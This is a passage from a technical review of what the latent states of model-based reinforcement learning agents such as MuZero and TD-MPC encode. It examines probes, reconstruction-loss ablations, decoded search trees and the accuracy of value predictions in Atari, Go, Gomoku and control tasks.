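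Leaving out the ball is a serious problem for an agent that plays from reconstructed frames. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) gave a trained Pong agent the output of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The reconstructions mostly left out the ball, and the agent scored much lower with them than with frames from a model that gave more weight to the pixels the agent relied on. MuZero doesn't use its decoded frames to play, so a ball missing from them doesn't affect its score.

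### A probe for the ball

Guei and colleagues' Breakout agent averaged about 359 points, while random play scores about 2 on Ye and colleagues' benchmark. The agent could hardly have scored this well without information about the ball, and that information has to be in the latent because the screen reaches MuZero only through the encoder. The score does not establish what form the information takes, though. The latent might contain the place where the ball will come down, which is where the paddle has to be, and not the ball's current coordinates.

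A probe could answer this, and the labels it needs already exist. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented source code for 22 games to find which of the console's 128 bytes of memory store which variable. Their labels include the ball's two coordinates in Breakout and Pong and the ghosts' positions in Ms. Pac-Man.

They used the labels to test several encoders with linear probes, after freezing the encoders. The score was F1, which combines how many of a probe's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. For small objects such as balls and missiles, the averages were:

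| Encoder | F1 for small objects |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest value) | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | 0.19 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.18 |
| Network that predicts the next frame | 0.31 |
| ST-DIM, Anand and colleagues' own method | 0.51 |
| Network trained on the labels | 0.66 |

ST-DIM learns to tell whether patches from two frames belong to consecutive moments, without reconstructing any pixels. The autoencoder, which does reconstruct them, did no better on small objects than a network with random weights. Anand and colleagues attribute this to how few pixels such objects cover. For the same reason, if the latents of Guei and colleagues' agents contain the ball, the agents probably learned to encode it more from the reward, value and policy losses than from the reconstruction loss.

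One could settle the question for MuZero by freezing the Breakout encoder and training a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe to predict the ball's coordinates from its latents. The test should use whole games held out from the probes' training, and an untrained encoder for comparison. Repeating it on unrolled latents would show how many steps ahead the ball's position can still be decoded. The models released by Guei and colleagues would be enough for a first attempt, although their baseline agent without a decoder would be a better subject.

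The ball's horizontal coordinate needs one more control. A good player keeps the paddle roughly under the ball, so a probe can guess this coordinate from the paddle's position alone. The probe would have to beat a prediction based only on the paddle. The vertical coordinate can't be guessed this way.

### Probes of models that predict frames

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) ran probes of this kind on two other systems, IRIS and DIAMOND, in Breakout and Pong. Both systems learn by predicting future frames, so the results aren't evidence about value equivalence. IRIS encodes each 64 by 64 frame as a 4 by 4 grid of tokens from a codebook of 512, then predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from a random image.

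Zhang froze both models, collected 10,000 frames per game and took the labels from the console's memory. The best $R^2$ values over all layers for Breakout were:

| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
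| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model, linear | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

In Pong, the linear probes located the ball much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang thinks this is probably because Pong has no bricks.

The decoded ball positions in Breakout are less precise than the $R^2$ values make them look. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere, an $R^2$ of 0.85 means a typical error of 11% of its horizontal range, and 0.58 means 19% of its vertical range. Both models also do better on the horizontal coordinate, which could be inferred from the paddle's position, but Zhang does not test for this.

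The baselines are weaker than they should be. Raw pixels contain the ball, so their negative score only shows that the linear probe overfitted or could not find it. The untrained model did worse than a constant guess even on the paddle and the game score, which a linear probe can read almost perfectly from raw pixels. Anand and colleagues, however, found that an untrained network was a strong baseline in Atari, averaging 0.51 over all variables in Breakout, against 0.17 for guessing the most common value. Zhang used the same penalty on large weights for all the linear probes, and tuning it for each case might narrow the gap between trained and untrained models.

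The part of IRIS that turns a frame into tokens already gave an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the horizontal position, so the transformer added only 0.02. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the nonlinear one 0.91, so anyone who had tried only a linear probe would have concluded that the layer held no information about the ball.

Zhang then tried to show that IRIS uses these variables. The experiment shifted the model's internal state $h$ by an amount $\alpha$ along the probe's direction $\hat w$,

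$$h' = h + \alpha \hat w$$

and measured how far the probabilities of the next tokens moved. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle alike. Zhang concludes that the model makes functional use of these directions. The test doesn't establish that, because a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the paper reports no random directions for comparison. Nor does it report whether the predicted ball moved to the place that the shift implied.

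At the largest shift, moving along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as moving along the ball's. Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle, but the paddle also takes up more of the screen, so moving it may alter more of the picture. Among single tokens, replacing the one that covers the score and part of the wall had the largest effect. A model that has to draw the score needs that token, even though an agent can keep the ball in play without it.

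A model can also represent the ball accurately and still be a poor simulator. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) studied five agents that learn world models, including DIAMOND. It froze the finished models and trained new policies from scratch inside them. Although the original agents played well, the new policies did far worse in the real game.

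## What an added reconstruction loss changes in MuZero and TD-MPC

Most of the decoded boards and screens so far come from agents that had a decoder in their training loss. To find out whether the decoder changed the agent, researchers have trained the same agent with and without it and compared the scores. Roughly equal scores would suggest that ordinary MuZero's latent lacks nothing the agent needs, but they would not show whether the latent omits details that don't matter or retains them.

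### Why an equal score is ambiguous

Suppose the encoder in the corridor outputs only the cell number. A reconstruction loss forces it to add the wall's colour, but the agent still walks right to the goal. If the encoder had instead kept the colour from the start, because its random initial weights preserved it and nothing in training removed it, the loss would change almost nothing and the agent would behave the same way. The scores are equal in both cases, so they can't show whether the latent contained the colour without the reconstruction loss, however many training runs are compared.

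Separating the two cases takes a second measurement, from a post-hoc or stop-gradient decoder on the ordinary agent:

| Decoder on the ordinary agent | Score unchanged by the loss | Score improved by the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs well | the details were already there | the loss helped learning in some other way |
| Reconstructs badly | the details were probably not needed | the details were probably missing and useful |

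Even with both measurements, these are only the most likely interpretations. A reconstruction loss gives the encoder a training signal at every step, but it also uses capacity on background details, and these effects can cancel out.

### MuZero on five tasks

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison of this kind in an appendix to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. The agent saw images in two tasks, Minipacman (a small version of Ms. Pac-Man with generated mazes) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets). In the other three, it received the state of a simulated body directly. It had to swing a double pendulum upright in Acrobot, run in Cheetah, and stand up in Humanoid.

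They tested three variants of MuZero, all of which use tree search to compute training targets. The "Learn" variant uses search for nothing else and picks its actions from the policy network. "Learn+Data" also searches when it acts during training. "Learn+Data+Eval" is full MuZero, which searches at test time as well. Without a reconstruction loss, the first two reached these percentages of full MuZero's score, with 0 for an untrained policy:

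| Task | Learn | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 88.1 |

Adding the reconstruction loss left performance "relatively unchanged" overall, though agents began improving sooner in every task except Humanoid. The clear exception was the "Learn" variant on Acrobot, which earned reward only with the loss. Hamrick and colleagues infer that without the loss, this variant's model was so poor that errors built up over the unrolled steps. They conclude that reconstruction makes the model more faithful, but they base this on scores and learning curves rather than direct measurements of the model's errors.

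Acrobot's sparse rewards may explain the exception. De Vries and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the faster learning in MountainCar. Until the agent first earns a reward, it can predict its reward and value targets almost perfectly even if its latent is the same for every pose. Full MuZero solved Acrobot without the reconstruction loss, presumably because searching during training led it to the reward.

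On the other tasks, what ordinary MuZero's latent contained can't be determined from the unchanged scores. For the three simulated bodies, the latent had 200 numbers, while Cheetah's observation has 17, so even an untrained encoder could have kept most of the observation. The scores may have stayed the same because the latent already held this information, which is at least as plausible as the agent not needing it.

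### Playing strength in Go, Gomoku and Atari

Guei and colleagues trained a baseline for each of their five games with the reconstruction weight set to zero and everything else the same, so the Atari baselines still had the consistency loss. For the board games, the agent with a decoder played 200 games against its baseline, with 400 simulations per move. These results are in Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, with the baseline fixed at 1000. The Atari scores are averages over the last 100 self-play games.

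| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

An 89-point lead in Go corresponds to about 125 wins in 200 games, which is too many to attribute to luck in those games. But the result comes from comparing only one trained network with one other, and two networks trained the same way can also differ in strength.

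The ablations give an idea of how large such differences are. In Go, one agent for each combination of reconstruction and consistency weights gave these ratings:

| Consistency weight | Reconstruction 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1131 | 919 | 1089 | 947 |
| 1 | 965 | 1035 | 977 | 1040 |

Four of the eight agents are weaker than the baseline. Without a consistency loss, raising the reconstruction weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the rating by 212 points, and raising it again to 1 restores 170 of them. It's hard to see why the reconstruction loss itself would do this. The eight ratings have a standard deviation of about 73 points, roughly three times what chance in 200 games would produce, so most of the scatter probably comes from differences between training runs. The average rating of 1013 is no real evidence that the decoder helps or harms.

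The Breakout scores show no clear trend either:

| Consistency weight | Reconstruction 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 351 | 351 | 331 | 367 |
| 1 | 384 | 382 | 359 | 359 |

With the consistency loss, the score drops by about 24 points between reconstruction-loss weights of 15 and 25, the same range in which the decoded screens became mostly correct. Learning to reconstruct the screen accurately may slightly reduce the agent's score, although without the consistency loss the agent scores best at the highest weight.

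The largest difference in the main comparison is in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent with the decoder scored 21% more. In Hamrick and colleagues' ten ordinary Ms. Pac-Man runs, the best run also scored 21% more than the worst. Scores in Pong can't improve much because both agents are close to the maximum of 21. Guei and colleagues reasonably conclude that a decoder does not significantly affect overall strength, but with one run per setting they could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

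### Levels the agent has not seen

All of these agents played the same games in training and testing. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained MuZero on Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games in which a program generates the levels. They then tested it on new levels. Their reconstruction loss adds the largest error of any single pixel value to the average error:

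$$L_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(o_i - \hat o_i)^2 + \max_i\,(o_i - \hat o_i)^2$$

Leaving a small white ball out of a black image barely changes the first term but raises the second by 1, so the decoder is less likely to omit small objects.

The table gives average scores on new levels, normalised so that 1 is roughly the best possible score:

| Training levels | MuZero | With reconstruction | Runs of each |
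|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 5 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.93 | 2 |

With 500 training levels, the agent scored 0.72 on those levels without reconstruction and 0.75 with it. A comparison on those levels alone would have looked much like the earlier ones. The conclusion that reconstruction is not needed therefore applies only to the situations in which researchers tested the agent.

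Anand and colleagues also made the second measurement. They attached a stop-gradient decoder to ordinary MuZero in two games, Chaser and Climber, and compared its reconstructions with the jointly trained agent's. In Chaser, the decoder recovered the character's position precisely from ordinary MuZero's latent at the current step, but not several steps ahead. With the jointly trained agent, the position was still recoverable after several steps. So ordinary MuZero's encoded latent contained the position, but its unrolled latent had either lost it or no longer held it in a form the decoder could use. This comparison rests on a few example frames.

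In Climber, reconstruction raised the score on new levels from 0.42 to 0.76, which suggests that some of the missing detail was useful. In Chaser, the median score was 0.24 with and without reconstruction. The paper's appendix describes a dramatic improvement in both games, which does not fit its table for Chaser. A different added loss, which trained the unrolled latent to identify the frame that really followed among other frames, raised the Chaser score to 0.89. Better latents could therefore help the agent a great deal even though reconstruction didn't, so an unchanged score with reconstruction doesn't rule out that the ordinary latent lacks something important, such as the character's future position.

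Anand and colleagues found that adding reconstruction made little difference to MuZero's success on new tasks in Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at new tasks without reconstruction and 18.5% with it. After training on ten, the rates were 26.5% and 25.0%. Reconstruction might have been expected to help most in this setting, because a detail that was irrelevant to the old task can matter when the rewards change. For instance, a second corridor task might reward the agent for going left whenever the wall is blue. Anand and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty may be finding out what the new task rewards, which a fuller latent does not solve.

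### TD-MPC with a decoder

In TD-MPC, the consistency loss already gives the encoder something to learn from at every step, so a decoder may have less to add. Matthies, Hafez and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Control with Self-supervised Representation Learning*, added one with a fourth loss term:

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L}_i + c_4\|D(z_i) - s_i\|^2$$

This is a jointly trained decoder, and the planner does not use it.

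Matthies and colleagues first tested the decoder on three tasks in which the agent receives the body's state directly. It improved learning speed and overall performance on Cheetah Run and on Finger Turn Hard, in which a robotic finger rotates an object to a target. On Acrobot Swingup, the agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse. The evidence for these gains is weaker than it looks, because they chose the weight $c_4$ separately for each task and took the baseline results from TD-MPC's public code repository instead of running the baseline themselves.

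For tasks with images as input, they ran both agents. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Task | TD-MPC, 100,000 steps | With decoder | TD-MPC, 500,000 steps | With decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 246 ± 73 | 191 ± 93 | 561 ± 35 | 435 ± 79 |
| Reacher Easy | 256 ± 116 | 319 ± 82 | 668 ± 217 | 768 ± 178 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 50 ± 100 | 55 ± 108 | 442 ± 187 | 392 ± 132 |

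According to the abstract, performance improves on both kinds of task, but this table does not support that for images. After 500,000 steps, only the 22% drop on Cheetah Run clearly exceeds the noise, at about three standard errors. The other two differences are less than one standard error.

Cheetah Run is the most informative of these tasks because the decoder helped when the agent received the body's state and hurt when it received images. Nearly all of the 17 state numbers describe the body the agent has to control, so learning to reconstruct them is close to learning the task. In an 84 by 84 pixel image, much of the reconstruction error comes from features such as the floor and the background. Matthies and colleagues also point to the noise and high dimension of images, as well as a lack of tuning. The image result is hard to explain if the original latent already held the whole picture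 in an easily decodable form, because the added loss would then have changed little. It fits better with an encoder that had dropped part of the image and did well without it. A decoder trained on the frozen baseline could have confirmed this, but Matthies and colleagues compared only the scores.

### What carries over to agents without a decoder

Designers of newer agents have cited equal scores as a reason to leave out the decoder. *UniZero* (2024) describes a MuZero-type agent with a transformer and a consistency loss, and compares training with and without a decoding loss on Pong and on VisualMatch, a memory task in which the agent sees a colour and must later identify it. Leaving out the decoder did not reduce performance, which the paper cites as support for the hypothesis that a latent needs only information relevant to decisions. The result supports leaving out the decoder, which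 also saves computation, but it is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis. In VisualMatch the encoder turns an image of 75 numbers into a latent of 64, so the latent might have held nearly the whole image even without a decoding loss.

There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for TD-MPC2 from 2025 or 2026. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025), which builds on TD-MPC2, justifies the missing decoder on the grounds that reconstruction takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary, because much of an observation is irrelevant to control. Francisco and colleagues suggest that the decoder-free design may explain why their TD-MPC2 agent's latents follow the pendulum's motion as well as they do, but they acknowledge that they did not test an agent with a decoder, such as DreamerV3.

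Images decoded from jointly trained agents are useful for judging ordinary agents mostly when the images are bad. A good image may be due to the reconstruction loss, as the Chaser frames several steps ahead appear to be. But if Guei and colleagues' Go boards blur after 20 unrolled moves even though the loss trained the latents to be decodable, boards decoded from an ordinary MuZero agent's latents are unlikely to be any clearer. This argument fails if the decoder is at fault, as it may have been in Breakout.

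## MuZero's search on latents that match no real position

When researchers decode a latent from a played game, they can compare the result with the true board or screen. MuZero's search also creates latents that match no real position, because below the root it can try illegal moves and continue after a win.

Schrittwieser and colleagues give two reasons why this should not matter. The policy network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in the training games. Training also treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the value network should keep predicting the same result however long the search continues. Similarly, once the corridor model reaches the goal in cell 4, it stays there whatever the agent does next.

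### A decoded search tree

Guei and colleagues examined such latents by decoding part of a Gomoku search tree from the agent they had trained jointly with a decoder. They show ten nodes of the tree, each with its true board, decoded board and value. The policy network gave probability $p$ to the move leading to a node. Values are from Black's point of view, so 1 is a certain win for Black.

| Node | Position | Decoded board | $p$ | Value |
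|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | root | sharp | – | 0.849 |
| A | legal | sharp | 0.114 | 0.962 |
| B | legal | sharp | 0.699 | 0.992 |
| D | legal | sharp | 0.972 | 0.953 |
| E | legal | sharp | 0.818 | 0.971 |
| C | stone placed on an occupied point | blurred | 0.0005 | 0.913 |
| F | White makes five in a row after Black has won | blurred | 0.0068 | 0.995 |
| G | after the end | blurred | 0.0100 | 0.992 |
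| H | after the end | blurred | 0.0069 | 0.995 |
| I | after the end | blurred | 0.0048 | 0.995 |

At the root, the agent's value estimate already predicts a win for Black. At A, B, D and E, the decoder reconstructs the stones accurately and the values are even higher.

At C, a player has put a stone on top of another. The observation can't represent this as a normal position, and the rules don't define what would follow. The decoded board is blurred, but the value network returns 0.913. An illegal move has no true value to compare this number with, but the search still averages it with the other values.

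At node F, Black has already won, but the search continues and White also completes a row of five. The value stays at 0.995, which suggests that the latent still records who won first. If the value network only looked for five in a row, White's row should distort the value. Nodes G, H and I are also past the end of the game, and their values are all higher than E's.

The grey stones described earlier were averages over real boards that shared a latent. The blur at nodes C and F is different because no real board corresponds to them. The decoder is extrapolating, so the darkness of a stone there is not a probability. Guei and colleagues take the blur as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with these states. The decoder learned from the same games, so the blur could equally mean that the decoder is unfamiliar with these states.

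The moves into F, G, H and I have low probabilities, between 0.0048 and 0.0100. A uniform policy over the board's 225 points would give each move 0.0044. Four nodes are too few to be sure, but the policy network may assign similar probabilities to all moves once the game is over. If so, it can't guide the search back to real positions, because none exist after the game ends.

### How long the winner stays in the latent

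Black is winning throughout this tree, so a value network that returned about 0.95 for any latent in this region would look just as good. Guei and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on 500 games from late in training. They unrolled each game from the opening position to its last move, continued for up to 100 more steps, and compared the predicted values with the real result. The values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end, then became much less accurate.

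Part of this success may come directly from training. The agent trained on sequences of five moves, some of which would run past the end of a game. Guei and colleagues do not say whether their code treats finished games as unchanging, as Schrittwieser and colleagues' does. If it does, the agent was trained on up to five steps past the end. Even so, steps six to ten would go beyond the training, and because Gomoku games last about 30 to 40 moves, the model had already gone that long without seeing a board by the time the game ended.

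Predicting the value after a win is also much easier than reconstructing the board, because the latent only has to preserve who won rather than the contents of all 225 points.

How much this matters for play depends on how often the search goes past the end of the game. Guei and colleagues counted the nodes beyond that point in trees of 16 to 1,600 simulations. Their share grew with the size of the search and as the game approached its last five moves, because fewer valid moves were left to explore. They describe a small share as inevitable, but their plot's scale runs to 80%, which suggests these nodes can make up most of a large tree just before the game ends.

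With 400 simulations, a Gomoku tree is about 15 moves deep on average. A search that starts five moves before the end of the game can run about ten moves past it, just within the range where the values are accurate. With over 10,000 simulations, the average depth is about 30, and a search from the same position could run 25 moves past the end, well outside that range.

### Averaging the errors away

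Value predictions can also be wrong in ordinary positions. In Gomoku, the mean squared difference between values from unrolled and encoded latents levels off at around 0.2, a typical difference of about 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite such errors because its search judges a move by the average value of all the positions explored after it, rather than by a single prediction.

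Suppose move A is worth 0.6 and move B is worth 0.5, and that every position below a move has the same true value as the move. The search evaluates four positions below each move, with prediction errors of −0.3, +0.2, +0.3 and −0.2 below A, and +0.2, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.3 below B. After one evaluation of each move, B looks better, at 0.7 against 0.3. After four, the errors cancel and the average predictions equal the true values.

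A constant bias does not cancel:

| Errors | Average for A | Average for B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel within each subtree | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| +0.3 at every position | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| +0.3 below B only | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |

In the second row, the values are wrong but the choice is right, because the bias is the same for both moves. MuZero's search even removes a shared bias of this kind. Before comparing moves, it rescales their average values by the smallest and largest in the tree,

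$$\bar Q = \frac{Q - \min Q}{\max Q - \min Q}$$

and adding 0.3 to every $Q$ leaves $\bar Q$ unchanged. In the third row, the agent picks the wrong move, and further simulations would not help if they had the same bias.

Guei and colleagues state the argument more formally, using the theory of UCT, an older form of tree search. UCT treats each move $i$ as a slot machine with an unknown average payout $\mu_i$. With exact payouts, the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. MuZero has only the value network's predictions, each with an error $\delta_{i,t}$, so the average after $n_i$ visits is

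$$\bar X_i = \mu_i + \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \frac{\delta_{i,1} + \delta_{i,2} + \dots + \delta_{i,n_i}}{n_i}$$

UCT's guarantee still holds if the average error $\Delta_i$ goes to zero. Guei and colleagues assume that individual errors tend to grow with depth, but that their average tends to shrink as the search adds more predictions.

The second assumption does nearly all the work. The value network is deterministic, so evaluating the same latent again repeats the same error, and averaging helps only if different latents have different errors. Positions below the same move also inherit its mistakes. If the dynamics network misplaces a stone at the first step, every later latent in that subtree may be affected. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

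$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho\right)$$

If the errors in 15 values each have variance $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, as in Gomoku, and are independent, the variance of their average is 0.013. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.107, and it stays above 0.1 however many values the search adds.

### Go, Gomoku and Pong

Guei and colleagues tested whether errors cancel by averaging values over $N$ successive positions of a game, once from encoded latents and once from unrolled latents. They measured the error between the two averages for $N = 1$, $15$ and $30$.

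In Go, the error was much lower with averages over 15 or 30 positions than with a single position. Gomoku showed a similar trend, although its games are so short that the 15- and 30-position averages hardly differed. Guei and colleagues conclude that the unrolled values fluctuate above and below the encoded ones.

In Pong, $N$ made no significant difference. The errors stayed bounded, but the unrolled values were consistently too high or too low. The formula above gives this result for a correlation of 1, when averaging has no effect. Guei and colleagues count Pong as support for their account because its errors stay bounded. But bounded errors aren't enough for the UCT argument, which holds only if the average error disappears. In the example, the bias below B was also bounded, and it still led to the wrong move.

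The Pong agent must therefore do well for some other reason. Its bias may be about the same for every action, as in the second row of the table. It may also hardly need the search, since Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network.

The errors might cancel in the board games because two players take turns. If the value network is slightly too optimistic about whichever player moves next, its error favours Black at one position and White at the next, and averaging over both removes it. In Pong, one agent makes all the decisions, so nothing reverses the sign of the error from step to step. Guei and colleagues don't test this explanation.

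The measurement has two limits. The averages follow the moves of a played game, while a search averages over many branches that nobody played. It also uses the agent's own values from encoded latents as the baseline, so it does not count mistakes that the agent makes even with the real board as input.

### More simulations

If averaging corrects the errors, a larger search should at least do no harm. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move in all five games, up to about 10,000, and expressed performance as a percentage of the result with 400:

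| Game | Effect of more simulations |
|---|---|
| Go | stronger play |
| Gomoku | stronger play |
| Pong | no change |
| Breakout | weaker play after thousands of simulations |
| Ms. Pac-Man | weaker play after thousands of simulations |

These agents had trained with only 16 simulations per move in the board games and 18 in Atari, so the improvement in Go and Gomoku is impressive. The Gomoku result also suggests that inaccurate values far beyond the end of a game do little harm, perhaps because the outcome is rarely in doubt by then. Pong's flat line is less informative because the agent was already close to the maximum score.

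In the first version of the paper, Guei and colleagues took the agent's decline in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man under a larger search as a sign that accumulated value errors eventually harm the search. In the revised version, they say only that this is possibly the reason. The caution is appropriate, because they did not test the averaging explanation in these two games. They measured averaged errors only in Go, Gomoku and Pong, which they chose because the dynamics networks there were comparatively robust.

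Schrittwieser and colleagues saw a milder version of this decline in Atari, where scores levelled off at around 100 simulations and fell only slightly with larger searches.

Decoded frames do not reliably predict whether an agent will get worse with large searches. In all three Atari games, the decoded frames drifted from the real ones after more than five steps, but only two of the agents got worse with large searches.

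### Values for actions the agent would not take

A larger search also spends more time on actions the agent would seldom choose. He et al. studied how accurate MuZero's model is for such actions. Their agents had neither a decoder nor a consistency loss, so the results apply to ordinary MuZero. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout.

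For a sequence of $h$ actions from a real state, they defined the error as the gap between the real and the predicted discounted rewards:

$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward predicted from the unrolled latent. This test is stricter than Guei and colleagues' because it compares the model with the environment rather than with the agent's own predictions. It leaves out the value network, so it measures only the encoder and the dynamics network, including its reward predictions.

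For a whole policy, He and colleagues averaged the difference over the sequences that the policy might produce before taking its absolute value. Errors in opposite directions could therefore cancel, much as in Guei and colleagues' argument. They still conclude that MuZero's model is not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own policy, which collected the training data. For that policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily towards the longest sequences used in training, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

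They then tried all 256 possible action sequences from each state, using sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences, and this trend seemed to become clearer with more training.

Cart Pole shows why this is a problem for planning. Every step earns a reward of 1 until the episode ends, so the error comes mostly from misjudging when the pole will fall. A skilled agent rarely drops the pole, so its recent games contain few examples of actions that make it fall.

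The model was also less accurate at evaluating policies better than the agent's current one. He et al. saved each agent at several points in training and used each saved model to evaluate the agent's policy from every other point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. Over 50 steps the errors were much larger, but the pattern was the same. If the model's estimate of a better policy is wrong, searching more deeply with that model is unlikely to find the policy.

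### How the policy network protects the search

He et al. tested this by running searches with the learned model and with the real environment. In some searches, the policy network guided the choice of actions as usual, while in others every action had the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that good value predictions could not hide a bad model.

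Without guidance from the policy network, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, search did better than using the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with search in the real environment. In Breakout, guided search did not beat the policy network.

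Random play probably makes the learned model look worse than it is in normal use. It follows unlikely actions, where the model is least accurate, whereas MuZero would stop and use the value network's estimate. With their ordinary search, the same agents did substantially better than their policy networks throughout training. He et al. note that this advantage may come partly from the value network.

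The policy network helps by keeping the search close to what the agent usually does. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues measured the model's errors along the paths the search explored. Searches guided by the policy network stayed closer to its preferences and had smaller errors than unguided ones. This direct measurement covers only one task, early in training, but the result fits the ranking of sequences in all three tasks.

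This protection weakens as the search grows. In Schrittwieser and colleagues' formula, the bonus for an action that the search has not yet tried is

$$p\,\sqrt{n}\left(1.25 + \log\frac{n + 19653}{19652}\right)$$

where $p$ is the action's prior probability and $n$ is the number of times the search has tried any action from that node. For the illegal move at C, with $p = 0.0005$, the bonus is 0.004 after 50 tries and 0.083 after 10,000. Because $\bar Q$ runs from 0 to 1, a bonus of 0.083 can be enough to make the search try a move when the alternatives look poor. A very large search therefore reaches more of the latents for which the model had little or no training. This could contribute to the decline in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, where unlikely actions are legal but the model may predict their results badly.

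### What value equivalence leaves open

A value-equivalent model can still assign wrong values to illegal moves, because the value-equivalence equations cover only policies that an agent could follow in the environment. Suppose the model of the corridor includes a third action, jumping, which the rules always forbid, and predicts a reward of 5 for a jump from cell 2. The model still gives the correct value for every policy that an agent could follow, since none of them include jumps. But a search that allows jumps below the root would send an agent in cell 3 back to cell 2, away from the goal, to collect a reward that does not exist. MuZero avoids such plans because its policy network gives forbidden moves almost no probability.

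After a Gomoku game has finished, MuZero's values remain accurate even though the latent may not correspond to any board, because the winner can no longer change. A blurred decoded board is therefore poor evidence that the value is wrong. The value can also be wrong when the decoded board is sharp, because the decoder and the value network can use different parts of the latent.

Legal moves that the agent would almost never play are better than the illegal move at C for comparing the decoded stones with the predicted value, because they lead to real boards against which both can be checked. He and colleagues measured the model's errors on unlikely actions without a decoder, and Guei and colleagues measured a decoder's average errors only along played games. Combining the two measurements would show whether the decoded board and the value go wrong together as the search moves away from the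 agent's own play.

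## TD-MPC2 on a pendulum: whether the decoded motion follows the physics

When an environment follows a known equation, researchers can compare a model with the truth even in states that the agent never visits. A pendulum is a simple case. In the swing-up task of the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, the agent applies a torque $u$ to bring a hanging pendulum upright and balance it there. The pendulum's angle $\theta$ obeys

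$$\ddot\theta = -\omega^2\sin\theta - \gamma\dot\theta + \kappa u$$

Gravity, damping and the agent's torque determine the pendulum's acceleration. Francisco and colleagues trained 35 TD-MPC2 agents on the pendulum task. After training, they fitted a linear readout to each agent and compared the decoded motion with the simulator's.

### A linear readout fitted on fast spins

The simulator describes the pendulum by its angular velocity and the sine and cosine of its angle. Francisco and colleagues passed these three numbers through a fixed random network with layers of 64 and 32 units, and gave the agents its 32 outputs instead. They use this "lift" to give a lookup-based baseline enough structure to work with. It also forces the agents to learn the physics in scrambled coordinates.

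The readout turns a latent $z$ into a prediction $\hat y$ of the 32 lifted numbers:

$$\hat y = Wz + b, \qquad E(W, b) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \|y_i - \hat y_i\|^2$$

Francisco and colleagues choose the $W$ and $b$ that minimise $E$, the squared error against the true lifted numbers $y_i$. The calibration set $\mathcal{A}$ contains states in which the pendulum spins faster than it normally would under random actions. Each state is also more than a fixed distance from everything in the replay buffer, which stores the past experience the agent trains on. The readout therefore can't have memorised the test motions, but it has to extrapolate to them from much faster ones.

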